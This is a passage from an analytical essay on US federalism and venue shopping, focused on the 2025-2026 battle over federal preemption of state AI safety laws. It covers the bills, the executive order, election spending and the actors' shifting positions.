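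Congress shows little sign of doing so. By late September the bill had not advanced beyond the hearing, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a broad privacy law this year was "vanishingly small". The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January. A narrower effort has made a little more progress. In June, leading House members of both parties agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's online safety bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) described the changes as a response to Democratic concerns, including concerns about state laws.

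The companies have tried for eight years to get what they want from Congress, without success. In the states they have won mostly mild laws, but those laws keep getting stricter. California's privacy advocates have done better by working within their own state. Their law has outlasted two federal bills that would have displaced much of it, and the second ballot measure makes it hard for state legislators to weaken it.

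## How parties and advocacy groups choose a level of government

Companies can ask for a federal ceiling, but legislators have to pass it. The laws Congress has passed don't match the parties' reputations, which are that Republicans defend the states and Democrats prefer national rules.

### Floors under Democrats, ceilings under Republicans

*Partisan Preemption* (SoRelle and Walker, 2016) compares the parties using an original dataset of federal laws that preempt state power. Their shorter account, *Both Democrats and Republicans care about ‘states’ rights’ — when it suits them* (2017), describes their survey of every such law enacted from 1990 to 2012. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 such laws in eight years. About the same number became law each year whichever party controlled the House. A party that valued state autonomy for its own sake should have passed fewer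 than the other.

The parties differed in the kind of preemption they chose. When Democrats controlled the House, 57% of the preemptive laws were floors. When Republicans did, 33% were floors and 67% were ceilings. A 2009 law passed under Democrats, for example, protected credit card customers and let states add further protections. A 2001 law passed under Republicans set federal rules for electric bicycles and overrode stricter state ones.

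SoRelle and Walker conclude that neither party has a principled position on states' rights. Each party chose the federal-state arrangement that suited its policy goals, Democrats to add regulation and Republicans to limit it. Each also supported state or local control on some issues and opposed it on others. In 2017 many Republicans wanted to give states more control over Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and to stop cities from protecting undocumented immigrants. Democrats took the opposite position on both.

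Another possible explanation for these percentages is that the parties legislate on different subjects. Democrats' floors were especially common in consumer protection and civil rights, and Republicans' ceilings in business and commerce. If consumer laws tend to be floors regardless of which party writes them, a Democratic House that passed more consumer laws would also pass more floors. But within public health and consumer safety, 75% of preemptive laws were floors under Democrats and 36% under Republicans. That gap is wider than the overall one, so different agendas can't be the whole explanation, although the category is broad enough to include very different laws.

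Divided government also complicates the comparison. The president and the House majority belonged to different parties in 13 of the 23 years, so many of these laws were compromises. A Democratic president, for example, might have accepted a ceiling to get any federal rule at all. Compromise should usually narrow the difference between the parties, but it makes the percentages a poor measure of what either party wanted. The House also changed hands only three times in the period, so some of the difference may come from events such as the financial crisis of 2008, which created demand for consumer protection while Democrats held the House.

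The Democrats' record can also be read as principled. Someone who sincerely believes that the national government should guarantee a minimum and leave states free to do more would support floors. The Republicans' record is harder to defend on principle, because a ceiling takes away the power that a supporter of states' rights wants states to keep.

### States as bases for the party out of power

The party that loses in Washington still governs many states. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *Partisan Federalism*, argues that this is a major reason states resist the federal government. In 2010 Republican officials in 27 states sued over President Obama's health care law, calling it an intrusion on state sovereignty. No Democratic state officials joined them. A few years earlier, after a Republican president barred federal money for embryonic stem cell research, Democratic officials in eight states passed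 laws to encourage and fund it.

A party can use the states it controls to pass laws it could not get through Congress, to sue the federal government, or to carry out federal programmes uncooperatively. It can do so because today's parties are cohesive and polarised, and the states and the federal government regulate many of the same subjects. An older theory held that parties protect the states because members of Congress depend on state politicians to get re-elected. Bulman-Pozen replies that this theory describes loose parties without firm platforms.

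Voters' loyalties also follow party lines, sometimes across state borders. People in all fifty states gave money to both candidates in Wisconsin's 2012 recall election for governor. *Federalism Part 2* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey that asked 1,059 American adults whether state governments work faster, more cheaply and with better ideas than the national government. On a five-point scale, Democrats' average agreement was 3.74 in strongly Democratic states and 3.44 in strongly Republican ones. Republicans' average was 3.21 in strongly Democratic states and 3.76 in strongly Republican ones.

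An election changes which states have a reason to object and which officials speak for them, so Tushnet's warning against treating a party as a single actor applies here too. Party also does not explain every objection. Florida's Republican governor, for example, disputed a Republican president's power to preempt state AI laws.

### Why elections don't reliably protect the states

James Madison expected voters to stop the national government from taking over the states' work unless they wanted it to. Bednar, in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, uses a formal model to show when voters fail to do this. The model leaves out parties and ideology. It assumes that the national government wants only to be re-elected, and that voters re-elect it if its results reach a threshold.

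If the national government keeps to its own work, its result is its competence C plus or minus luck of up to δ. If it moves into state business, it is less effective, so its competence falls to θC, where θ is between 0 and 1. Luck can then add or subtract up to ερ, where ε is how unpredictable the policy area is and ρ is how able the state government is. An able state government widens the range because the national government may get credit for the state's success or lose credit to the state.

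Suppose T is 10, δ is 2 and θ is 0.9. The table gives the chance of re-election for three invented governments when luck in state business can add or subtract 6, and when it can add or subtract only 0.3.

| National government | Keeps to its own work | Enters a risky state field (±6) | Enters a predictable state field (±0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, C = 9 | 25% | 34% | 0% |
| Middling, C = 10.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0% |
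| Strong, C = 11.5 | 87.5% | 53% | 100% |

The weak government will probably lose if it does nothing, so it takes a chance on the risky field. The strong government will probably win, so it moves into the predictable field to remove the remaining risk. Only the government of middling strength leaves the states alone. Both moves make the average result for voters a tenth worse, but the governments make them because voters will judge the outcome without knowing who deserves the credit.

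Bednar concludes that courts may be right to enforce the boundary, since the threat of judicial review makes encroachment less effective and so less tempting. In the model, politicians in both parties want credit for solving problems, even when they do not object to what the states are doing, which may be another reason Clinton and Bush signed equal numbers of preemptive laws. AI policy is unusually unpredictable, so in this model a national government that expects to lose the next election may be especially tempted to take it over.

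### Do officials and voters change their minds too?

In *Concede or Resist?*, Toole, Henderson and Artiles (2023) asked 520 local officials whether they supported preemption by governors' executive orders in general. The officials then imagined that their governor had issued orders blocking local environmental rules. The scenario was the same for everyone, except that one group read that the governor was a Republican, another read that the governor was a Democrat, and a third read nothing about party. Officials generally opposed preemption, but opposed it substantially more when the governor belonged to the other party. The effect was especially strong among Democrats told of a Republican governor.

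In *Concede or Resist?* (2025), Alexandra Artiles later reported two experiments with more than 1,000 local officials. Officials were again much more opposed when the other party controlled the state government, and significantly more supportive when their own did. They were also more willing to sue, refuse to comply, pass a resolution or campaign for more autonomy when the other party was in control.

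This comes close to testing only whether an actor keeps its view of a level of government when control changes hands, and many officials did not. Their motive is less clear, because an official who reads that a Republican governor has blocked local environmental rules may reasonably expect weaker rules to follow, even though the question doesn't say so. Some officials may therefore have been reacting to the likely policy and others to the party label, neither of which concerns whether states or cities are better placed to make environmental rules.

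Voters shift too, but the size of the shift depends on the question. Goldberg and colleagues used surveys from 1987 to 2026 on whether the national government should run only what lower levels cannot. In both parties, agreement was on average just three percentage points higher when the other party held the White House. Answers are more partisan when the questions are about specific policies. *Partisanship and Support for Devolving Concrete Policy Decisions to the States* (2025) found in a 2022 survey that Democrats and Republicans often differed substantially over which policies states should decide. In both parties, support for state decisions depended on who controlled the respondent's state legislature. The differences between the parties came largely from the people most likely to hear what party leaders say.

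Conservative voters may apply their principles about federalism more consistently than liberal voters do. *Ideology and Support for Federalism in Theory—And in Practice* (Glaser, Berry and Schildkraut, 2023) examines issues on which a person's principles and policy preferences conflict, including California's car emission standards. In 2018, 58% of conservatives said California should be allowed to keep its standards if the federal government weakened the national ones, as did 52% of conservatives who did not believe in climate change. Among liberals the figure was 83%, which Glaser and colleagues take as a sign that liberals back whichever level of government gives them the policy they want.

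That reading of the liberals' answer is open to question. The survey described a federal standard that California could exceed, so a liberal who believes in national minimum standards could say yes without inconsistency. The same study's COVID-19 figures even suggest that liberals kept to their view of which level of government should act despite distrusting the president. In 2020, with Donald Trump in office, 76% of liberals said the federal government should be handling the pandemic, although only 24% trusted it more than their state government to do so.

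If most conservatives would let California keep its rules, their opinions can't easily explain why Republicans in Congress cancelled those rules in 2025. Politicians have so much freedom here partly because few voters pay attention. Jacobs (2017), in *An Experimental Test of How Americans Think about Federalism*, found that people generally don't consider which level of government is involved when they judge a policy. But political leaders can prompt them to. Kam and Mikos (2007), in *Do Citizens Care about Federalism?*, ran a national survey experiment about a federal ban on physician-assisted suicide, which Oregon had legalised. Trust in state governments and beliefs about federalism made people less willing to support the ban when leaders urged them to consider federalism. Voters may therefore restrain Congress mainly when a prominent politician makes the case for the states, and politicians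 usually do that when it serves their own interests.

### Advocacy groups: habit, identity and learning

Parties run governments and so control some venues themselves, while advocacy groups have to persuade the people who run them, often with little money and poor information about where they can win. The Canadian forest campaigners whom Pralle studied chose venues partly by experiment and partly to suit their organisations' identities. Such groups come to prefer certain venues and may miss openings elsewhere. How often they look for a new venue affects how fast policy changes.

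*The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) describes groups that were more willing to change venues. Farmers in eastern Washington and northern Idaho grow Kentucky bluegrass for seed and used to burn the stubble after harvest, sending smoke into nearby cities. Clean-air campaigners in the two states chose different venues. Ley and Weber interviewed 35 people and concluded that a new group weighs its own political, legal and technical resources, its opponents' resources, and how open each venue is to it.

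In Idaho, farmers and their allies in mining and forestry dominated the legislature, which in 1999 had put the state's agriculture department in charge of field burning. A group called Safe Air for Everyone (SAFE) had few political resources but could get help from volunteer lawyers, so it went to federal court:

1. In 2002 SAFE sued growers under a federal hazardous waste law. The judge dismissed the case because farmers used the stubble to help the next crop grow, so it was not waste.
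2. The case left a public record of the harm from smoke and brought SAFE into contact with experienced environmental lawyers. They noticed that Idaho's federally approved air quality plan did not list field burning as an allowed source of pollution.
3. Idaho's legislature amended the plan in 2005, and the Environmental Protection Agency approved the change. SAFE appealed, and a federal appeals court found the approval "arbitrary and capricious".
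4. In 2008 the two sides agreed to move regulation of burning to the state's environmental agency, and the legislature approved the deal unanimously.

Washington's campaigners began with few resources, so they tried negotiation. From 1990 to 1995 they met growers at a summit to seek a compromise, but made almost no progress. Growers then persuaded the state legislature to limit the county air authority's control over when they could burn. The public backlash led to a new group, Save Our Summers, which filled the authority's meetings with supporters and recruited local doctors. The authority's board voted 3 to 2 to phase out burning over seven years. Growers asked the state Department of Ecology to overturn the decision, but the department backed the board and in 1998 ended bluegrass burning across the state.

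Neither group seems to have had a theory about which level ought to regulate smoke. SAFE went to the federal courts because the state was closed to it, while Save Our Summers started with a county board because it had the most support there. The growers also shopped for venues, moving from the summit to the legislature and then to a state agency. Ley and Weber call their findings suggestive, and they built the framework from the two cases it explains. Both groups eventually won, so the cases can't show how often a group adapts and still loses. The contrast with Pralle may be partly because new groups have fewer habits to break.

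Changing venue may be rarer than such cases suggest, since researchers are more likely to write about a campaign that moved. Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization?*, studied a broader set of nonprofits that take part in policymaking, most of which don't call themselves advocacy groups. They found that these organisations approach both the executive and legislative branches, but this doesn't show that they switch between them, since an organisation can lobby both at once. *A venue‐based approach to understanding advocacy by environmental nonprofits* (2023) drew on interviews with 24 groups in Colorado, New Mexico and Oklahoma about their work with legislatures, agencies, courts, governors and ballot measures, and found that they seldom shifted from one venue to another.

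The sample is small, but the result fits privacy groups' complaint that they couldn't fight technology companies in every state at once. If most groups stay where they already have staff and contacts, venue shopping is mainly open to companies, parties and the best-funded campaigns.

### AI advocates in the states, at the ballot box and in court

With Congress blocked, supporters of stricter AI rules turned to state legislatures. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The next year, its sponsor and some of the same advocacy groups returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. Like the field-burning campaigners, they adapted, but they changed their proposal instead of the venue.

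Some of the people involved have since tried to move to the federal level. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 but lost the Democratic primary to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Advocates who went to the states only because Congress was blocked now have more reason to try Congress again, since Democrats won the midterm elections. But a Republican president can still veto what Congress passes, so advocates who stay in the states for now may be realistic.

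Local voters have given opponents of the AI industry their clearest wins. In the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The functional case for deciding this locally is good, because the people nearby live with the noise and the demand for water and power. That case doesn't extend to people who oppose a data centre to slow AI development everywhere. Such opponents favour a local referendum because they are likely to win it, much as the opponents of public housing did in Schattschneider's account. The tactic may achieve little, because a company that loses a vote in one county can often build in another. The 40 out of 41 figure probably overstates general opposition if the measures reached the ballot mostly where opponents were already organised.

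On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a national consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

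The plaintiffs are asking one court to use one state's consumer law to make a decision that would affect the whole world. It is hard to argue that a state court is the best body to make that decision, so expected results probably influenced the choice. The plaintiffs can answer that most of the defendants have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and that California has the right to regulate business done in the state. Before a judge considers the danger, they must show that they lost money or property, which California has required of private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law since 2004. A loss could still help them later. SAFE lost its first case after stretching a waste law to cover smoke, but the evidence and contacts it gained helped it win the next one.

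## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Much of the AI industry has been asking Congress to block California's AI rules. Public Citizen and its allies, meanwhile, are asking a California court to stop the AI companies. Since mid-2025, Republican leaders, the White House and some Democrats have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and several new bills. Congress had not approved any override by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) thinks could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences between states.

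### The state laws at stake

Four laws come up most often:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. As passed, it gave them 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
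- **Illinois' SB 315**, passed in 2026, borrows from both and adds an independent audit of whether a developer follows its own policies.
- **Colorado's AI Act** of 2024 had a different aim. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions about things like jobs and loans to guard against discrimination. Colorado postponed the act, then replaced it before it took effect.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the first three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They overlap enough that a developer that complies with the Illinois law has probably done most of the work needed to comply with the other two.

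A broad federal override would reach much further. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). These numbers make the patchwork of state laws look worse than it is. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, says that most state AI laws do things like set up study committees, or place no duties on companies that develop or use AI.

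### Two defeats in 2025

The sponsors of the ten-year moratorium cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money before the Senate voted on it in July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the 99 votes against it suggest, because one of them came from Ted Cruz, a main supporter of the moratorium who was soon pushing for preemption again.

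In November Republicans circulated new language to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump backed the idea. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, opposed the plan and a proposed executive order on the same subject. In December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

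Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. That lack united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against preemption, though they agree on little else. The industry was already shifting its position. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had endorsed a federal framework that the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier. Every serious bill in 2026 offered some federal rules in exchange for preemption, which supports the article's explanation.

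### What the executive order has achieved

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Since an order cannot preempt state law, this one told officials to put pressure on the states in other ways. The results so far are modest:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast mentions suits against Colorado's act by the Justice Department and by Elon Musk's company xAI, but the state rewrote the act before any court ruled. An Associated Press story from June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), nevertheless found no indication that the administration had enforced the order in court. Perhaps the department joined xAI's case instead of starting its own, which would make both accounts true.
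- **A list of bad laws.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. The Next Web reported that it did so on time and singled out laws in Colorado, California and New York. MultiState reported that it missed the deadline, and is probably the better source because it follows state AI laws week by week.
- **Money.** States with onerous laws were to lose access to some of the funds in BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The June story found no sign that the administration had withheld any.
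- **Agencies.** In July, Broadband Breakfast reports, both voting members of the Federal Trade Commission agreed to invite comments on a draft policy statement. The draft describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The order's biggest success may be in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had postponed the original act before Trump signed the order, and industry was also pressing for changes, so the state might have weakened the act even without the order.

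### Pressure on state legislators

The White House has also lobbied states directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who report safety concerns. It capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved the bill unanimously. White House officials spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to proceed. On February 12 they wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". They suggested no changes, and the bill went no further.

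MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes a similar case in Tennessee. On March 24, Republican state senator Ken Yager urged colleagues to support a bill covering both frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed its frontier model provisions. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. Virginia legislators held back for a similar reason, and frontier model bills in Nebraska and Florida stalled or lost provisions.

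Most state AI bills fail even without White House opposition. Only about 12% of those introduced in 2025 became law, so a stalled bill in Nebraska is weak evidence of federal influence. The evidence is much stronger in Utah, where the White House objected in writing, and in Tennessee, where the sponsor changed course within two weeks.

The threat to withhold money seems to have worked better than any penalty. Few AI bills are worth risking $900 million when state legislators don't know whether the administration can lawfully take the money away.

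The White House was most successful where it had Republican allies. In Illinois, SB 315 passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. If developers follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, stopping a bill in Utah does little to reduce their obligations while the California, New York and Illinois laws remain. Stopping it might still matter politically, since a similar law in a Republican state would make it harder to dismiss these rules as a Democratic project.

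### The federal proposals of 2026

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules it would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 18 | Draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models; most laws on digital replicas of people | A duty of care for high-risk AI; a right to sue developers |
| March 20 | White House framework | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome national standard" |
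| June 4 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| June | Talks between Blackburn and the White House | Some state AI laws | Online child safety, digital replica and age verification rules |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Laws on three aspects of catastrophic risk | Similar to the June draft, plus a power to halt dangerous models |
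| September | Senate draft | State AI laws; scope not public | A duty of care; a power to block unsafe models |

The White House framework, a set of recommendations to Congress, came closest to preempting state laws while putting very little in their place. Blackburn's draft bill, from two days earlier, combined preemption with rules that many AI companies would strongly oppose. It would have let private parties sue developers, and it would have repealed Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A developer could easily prefer the existing state laws to Blackburn's bill.

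The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, with two more members from each party. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the laws it would have displaced, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

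House Democrats rejected the draft federal AI bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that they were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

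Much of the disagreement was about how broadly to read the word "development." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft threatened laws protecting children, artists and civil rights. The sponsors could answer that it exempted laws on the use of AI. But a state might require a company to test a chatbot for harm to children before releasing it. That rule is meant to protect users, yet it applies while the company is developing the product, so a court might well decide that the draft preempted it.

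Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But he thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would be worse than nothing unless Congress changed it.

Meanwhile the White House was working on a different bargain. Axios' *Scoop* reported in June that it would support some of Congress's other technology priorities in return for preempting some state AI laws. Blackburn led the talks for the senators. The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on unauthorised digital copies of people, and age verification. Combining these measures with preemption made sense because child-safety groups had helped defeat preemption twice. By late November the bargain had produced no statute.

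### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their June draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had the same six sponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how it would work:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it.
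2. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it complies.
3. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to check whether its safeguards are adequate.
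4. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce may suspend its development, release or internal use. A final order lasts 90 days and the secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.

The suspension power extends to much more than the state laws the bill would displace. The June draft defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million a year. The new test also covers companies that spend heavily on AI but don't yet earn much from it.

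In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would therefore preempt Illinois' audit requirement. California's training data law, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. A law restricting how employers use AI would probably survive too, because the bill exempts rules for companies that use AI systems. It also exempts laws protecting minors.

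The change won over some critics, including Nat Purser, who welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. It is less clear how long the preemption would last. Trahan's office lists no expiry date, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a report on a panel held on December 1, describes it as lasting three years, as in the June draft.

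The Senate was working on its own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text by mid-September.

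In little more than a year, preemption's supporters in Congress had gone from offering no federal rules to discussing a power to stop a model's release. This fits the earlier worked example, in which industry should accept a stricter national rule when state laws become a more credible threat. New York and Illinois had both passed frontier laws in the meantime. But state laws alone don't explain why senators wanted a power that no state had created. The technology had also changed, and Bullock thinks Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, made the administration take the national security risks of AI more seriously.

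### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred the use of this money for elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

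Published totals for the spending differ because they count different things:

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, whole cycle, from federal filings up to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, whole cycle | Stan |

The lowest figure, from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), leaves out the general election. In the South Carolina Senate race, federal filings showed $3.2 million of spending by Leading the Future's network, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. That difference could account for about a quarter of the gap between the other two figures, $72.3 million and $79 million.

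Gage's total includes $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from its opponents. The second figure includes Public First and groups that attack candidates as too close to the AI industry, with money from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and others. Still, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more on these races, which is unusual in a fight with a large industry.

Neither side's total includes everything it spent. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025 and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. These figures suggest it spent far more than the $27.9 million total for the whole industry side. Part of the gap may be pledges included in the $125 million. The trackers also count only spending for or against candidates for Congress, so they exclude salaries, general advertising and state races.

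The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York, which Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, lost. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on it at $21.3 million. Stan reports a total of about $23 million, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. After that race, the industry's super PACs became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and lost all three of the competitive races it entered.

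The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so it is hard to tell whether AI money changed any of these results. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about preemption.

### Where the main actors stand

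Public statements and actions show each actor's position only roughly, and Meta's show it least directly. Meta set up a political fund for state elections in 2025, and it belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose chief executive, Matt Schruers, spoke on the panel that Keith covered. As with the carmakers, a trade association's view is weak evidence of what one member wants.

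| Actor | Earlier position | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 2025: asks the White House to shield firms in a voluntary federal programme from state rules | September 2026: endorses four California bills and urges states to legislate until Congress acts |
| Anthropic | June 2025: Amodei opposes the ten-year moratorium and asks for a federal transparency standard | 2026: gives $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards |
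| Meta | September 2025: sets up a political fund for state elections | December 2026: the CCIA calls for one standard in all 50 states |
| Andreessen Horowitz | September 2025: argues that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily | November 2026: Leading the Future, which its founders fund, says it will campaign again in 2028 |
| Republicans in Washington | July 2025: all but one senator reject the moratorium, but party leaders try again in November | September 2026: Thune and Cruz negotiate a bill that combines preemption with a duty of care |
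| Democrats in Congress | November 2025: Matsui's letter opposes a moratorium | November 2026: Trahan proposes a federal floor |
| Republican state officials | February 2026: Fiefia defends his Utah bill against the White House | June 2026: 98 legislators oppose preemption in the House draft |
| Democratic state officials | May 2026: Polis signs a weaker replacement for Colorado's AI Act | June 2026: 104 legislators oppose preemption in the House draft |
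| EPIC | December 2025: says the president cannot "eliminate" state laws | December 2026: would accept a national law that matches the strongest state protections |

### Who has changed level

Republican state officials have the best record on the first part of the consistency test, which is whether an actor keeps favoring the same level of government when control changes hands. Fiefia said it was especially important to stand up for states' rights with a fellow Republican in the White House. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, also a Republican, has said that states should keep the power to regulate AI. Both took a political risk by disagreeing with a president of their own party.

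State officials do have an interest of their own, though, because they gain power when states decide. Letting cities pass stricter AI laws than the state's would be a harder test for them. Fiefia's view is more specific than "leave it to the states". On the December panel he said that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should handle issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. His own bill was partly about catastrophic risks, but he explains that states have stepped in because Congress hasn't acted. He plans to reintroduce the bill next year, and his explanation will look weaker if Congress passes a frontier AI law and he still pursues his own.

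The Trump administration has been inconsistent in its opposition to differing state AI laws. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that 50 states were regulating AI in 50 different ways. Yet the administration fought state frontier bills that resembled one another while letting states write their own rules on companion chatbots, where differences are multiplying quickly. Legislators in 27 states filed 78 chatbot safety bills in the first two months of 2026. Following 27 sets of chatbot rules would be no easier even if one accepts that protecting children is traditionally a state responsibility. Sacks also objected to "blue states trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models", which is a complaint about what the laws would do, regardless of which level of government passes them.

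Blackburn has changed sides more openly. She had not supported the administration's earlier attempt at preemption, but in June she was leading the talks on a new one. Her spokesperson stressed that the package would protect children, creators and communities and was not a blanket ban on state AI laws. Her position depended on the outcome, but she wanted the same outcome throughout. She dropped her opposition to preemption, which had previously come with nothing in return, once it was paired with laws she had long wanted.

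Trahan still wants Congress to set AI rules, but she has switched from a ceiling on state rules to a floor. Her July bill would have stopped states from adding obligations in the three areas it covered. On November 19, two weeks after the election, her office published a new summary calling for "floor preemption". The election made Republican votes in the House less important but did not change the technical case for uniform rules. Trahan may have wanted a floor all along and accepted a ceiling to get a bipartisan bill. State officials, including Michael Moore, a state senator from her own state, had also been pressing her since June. Whatever her reasons, the change fits SoRelle and Walker's finding that Congress tends to write floors when Democrats control the House and ceilings when Republicans do.

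Among the companies, OpenAI has changed its position the most. In September its position was close to the one Anthropic had taken publicly since 2025, that a federal rule would be best but states should act while Congress doesn't. Anthropic has been more consistent. Its opposition to the moratorium also went against its immediate interest in having fewer rules, although a company that already takes costly precautions loses less from rules that also bind its competitors.

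Andreessen Horowitz and its allies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws throughout the fight, though in late 2025 they became more willing to accept federal rules in return. A Democratic Congress is a better test of whether they want a national rule for its own sake, because that rule may be stricter than California's.

So far industry hasn't turned back to the states. On the December panel Schruers still wanted a national standard, arguing that conflicting requirements hit small businesses hardest. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonised national approach. If he means it, he should oppose Trahan's floor, which lets states differ, and accept a strict ceiling.

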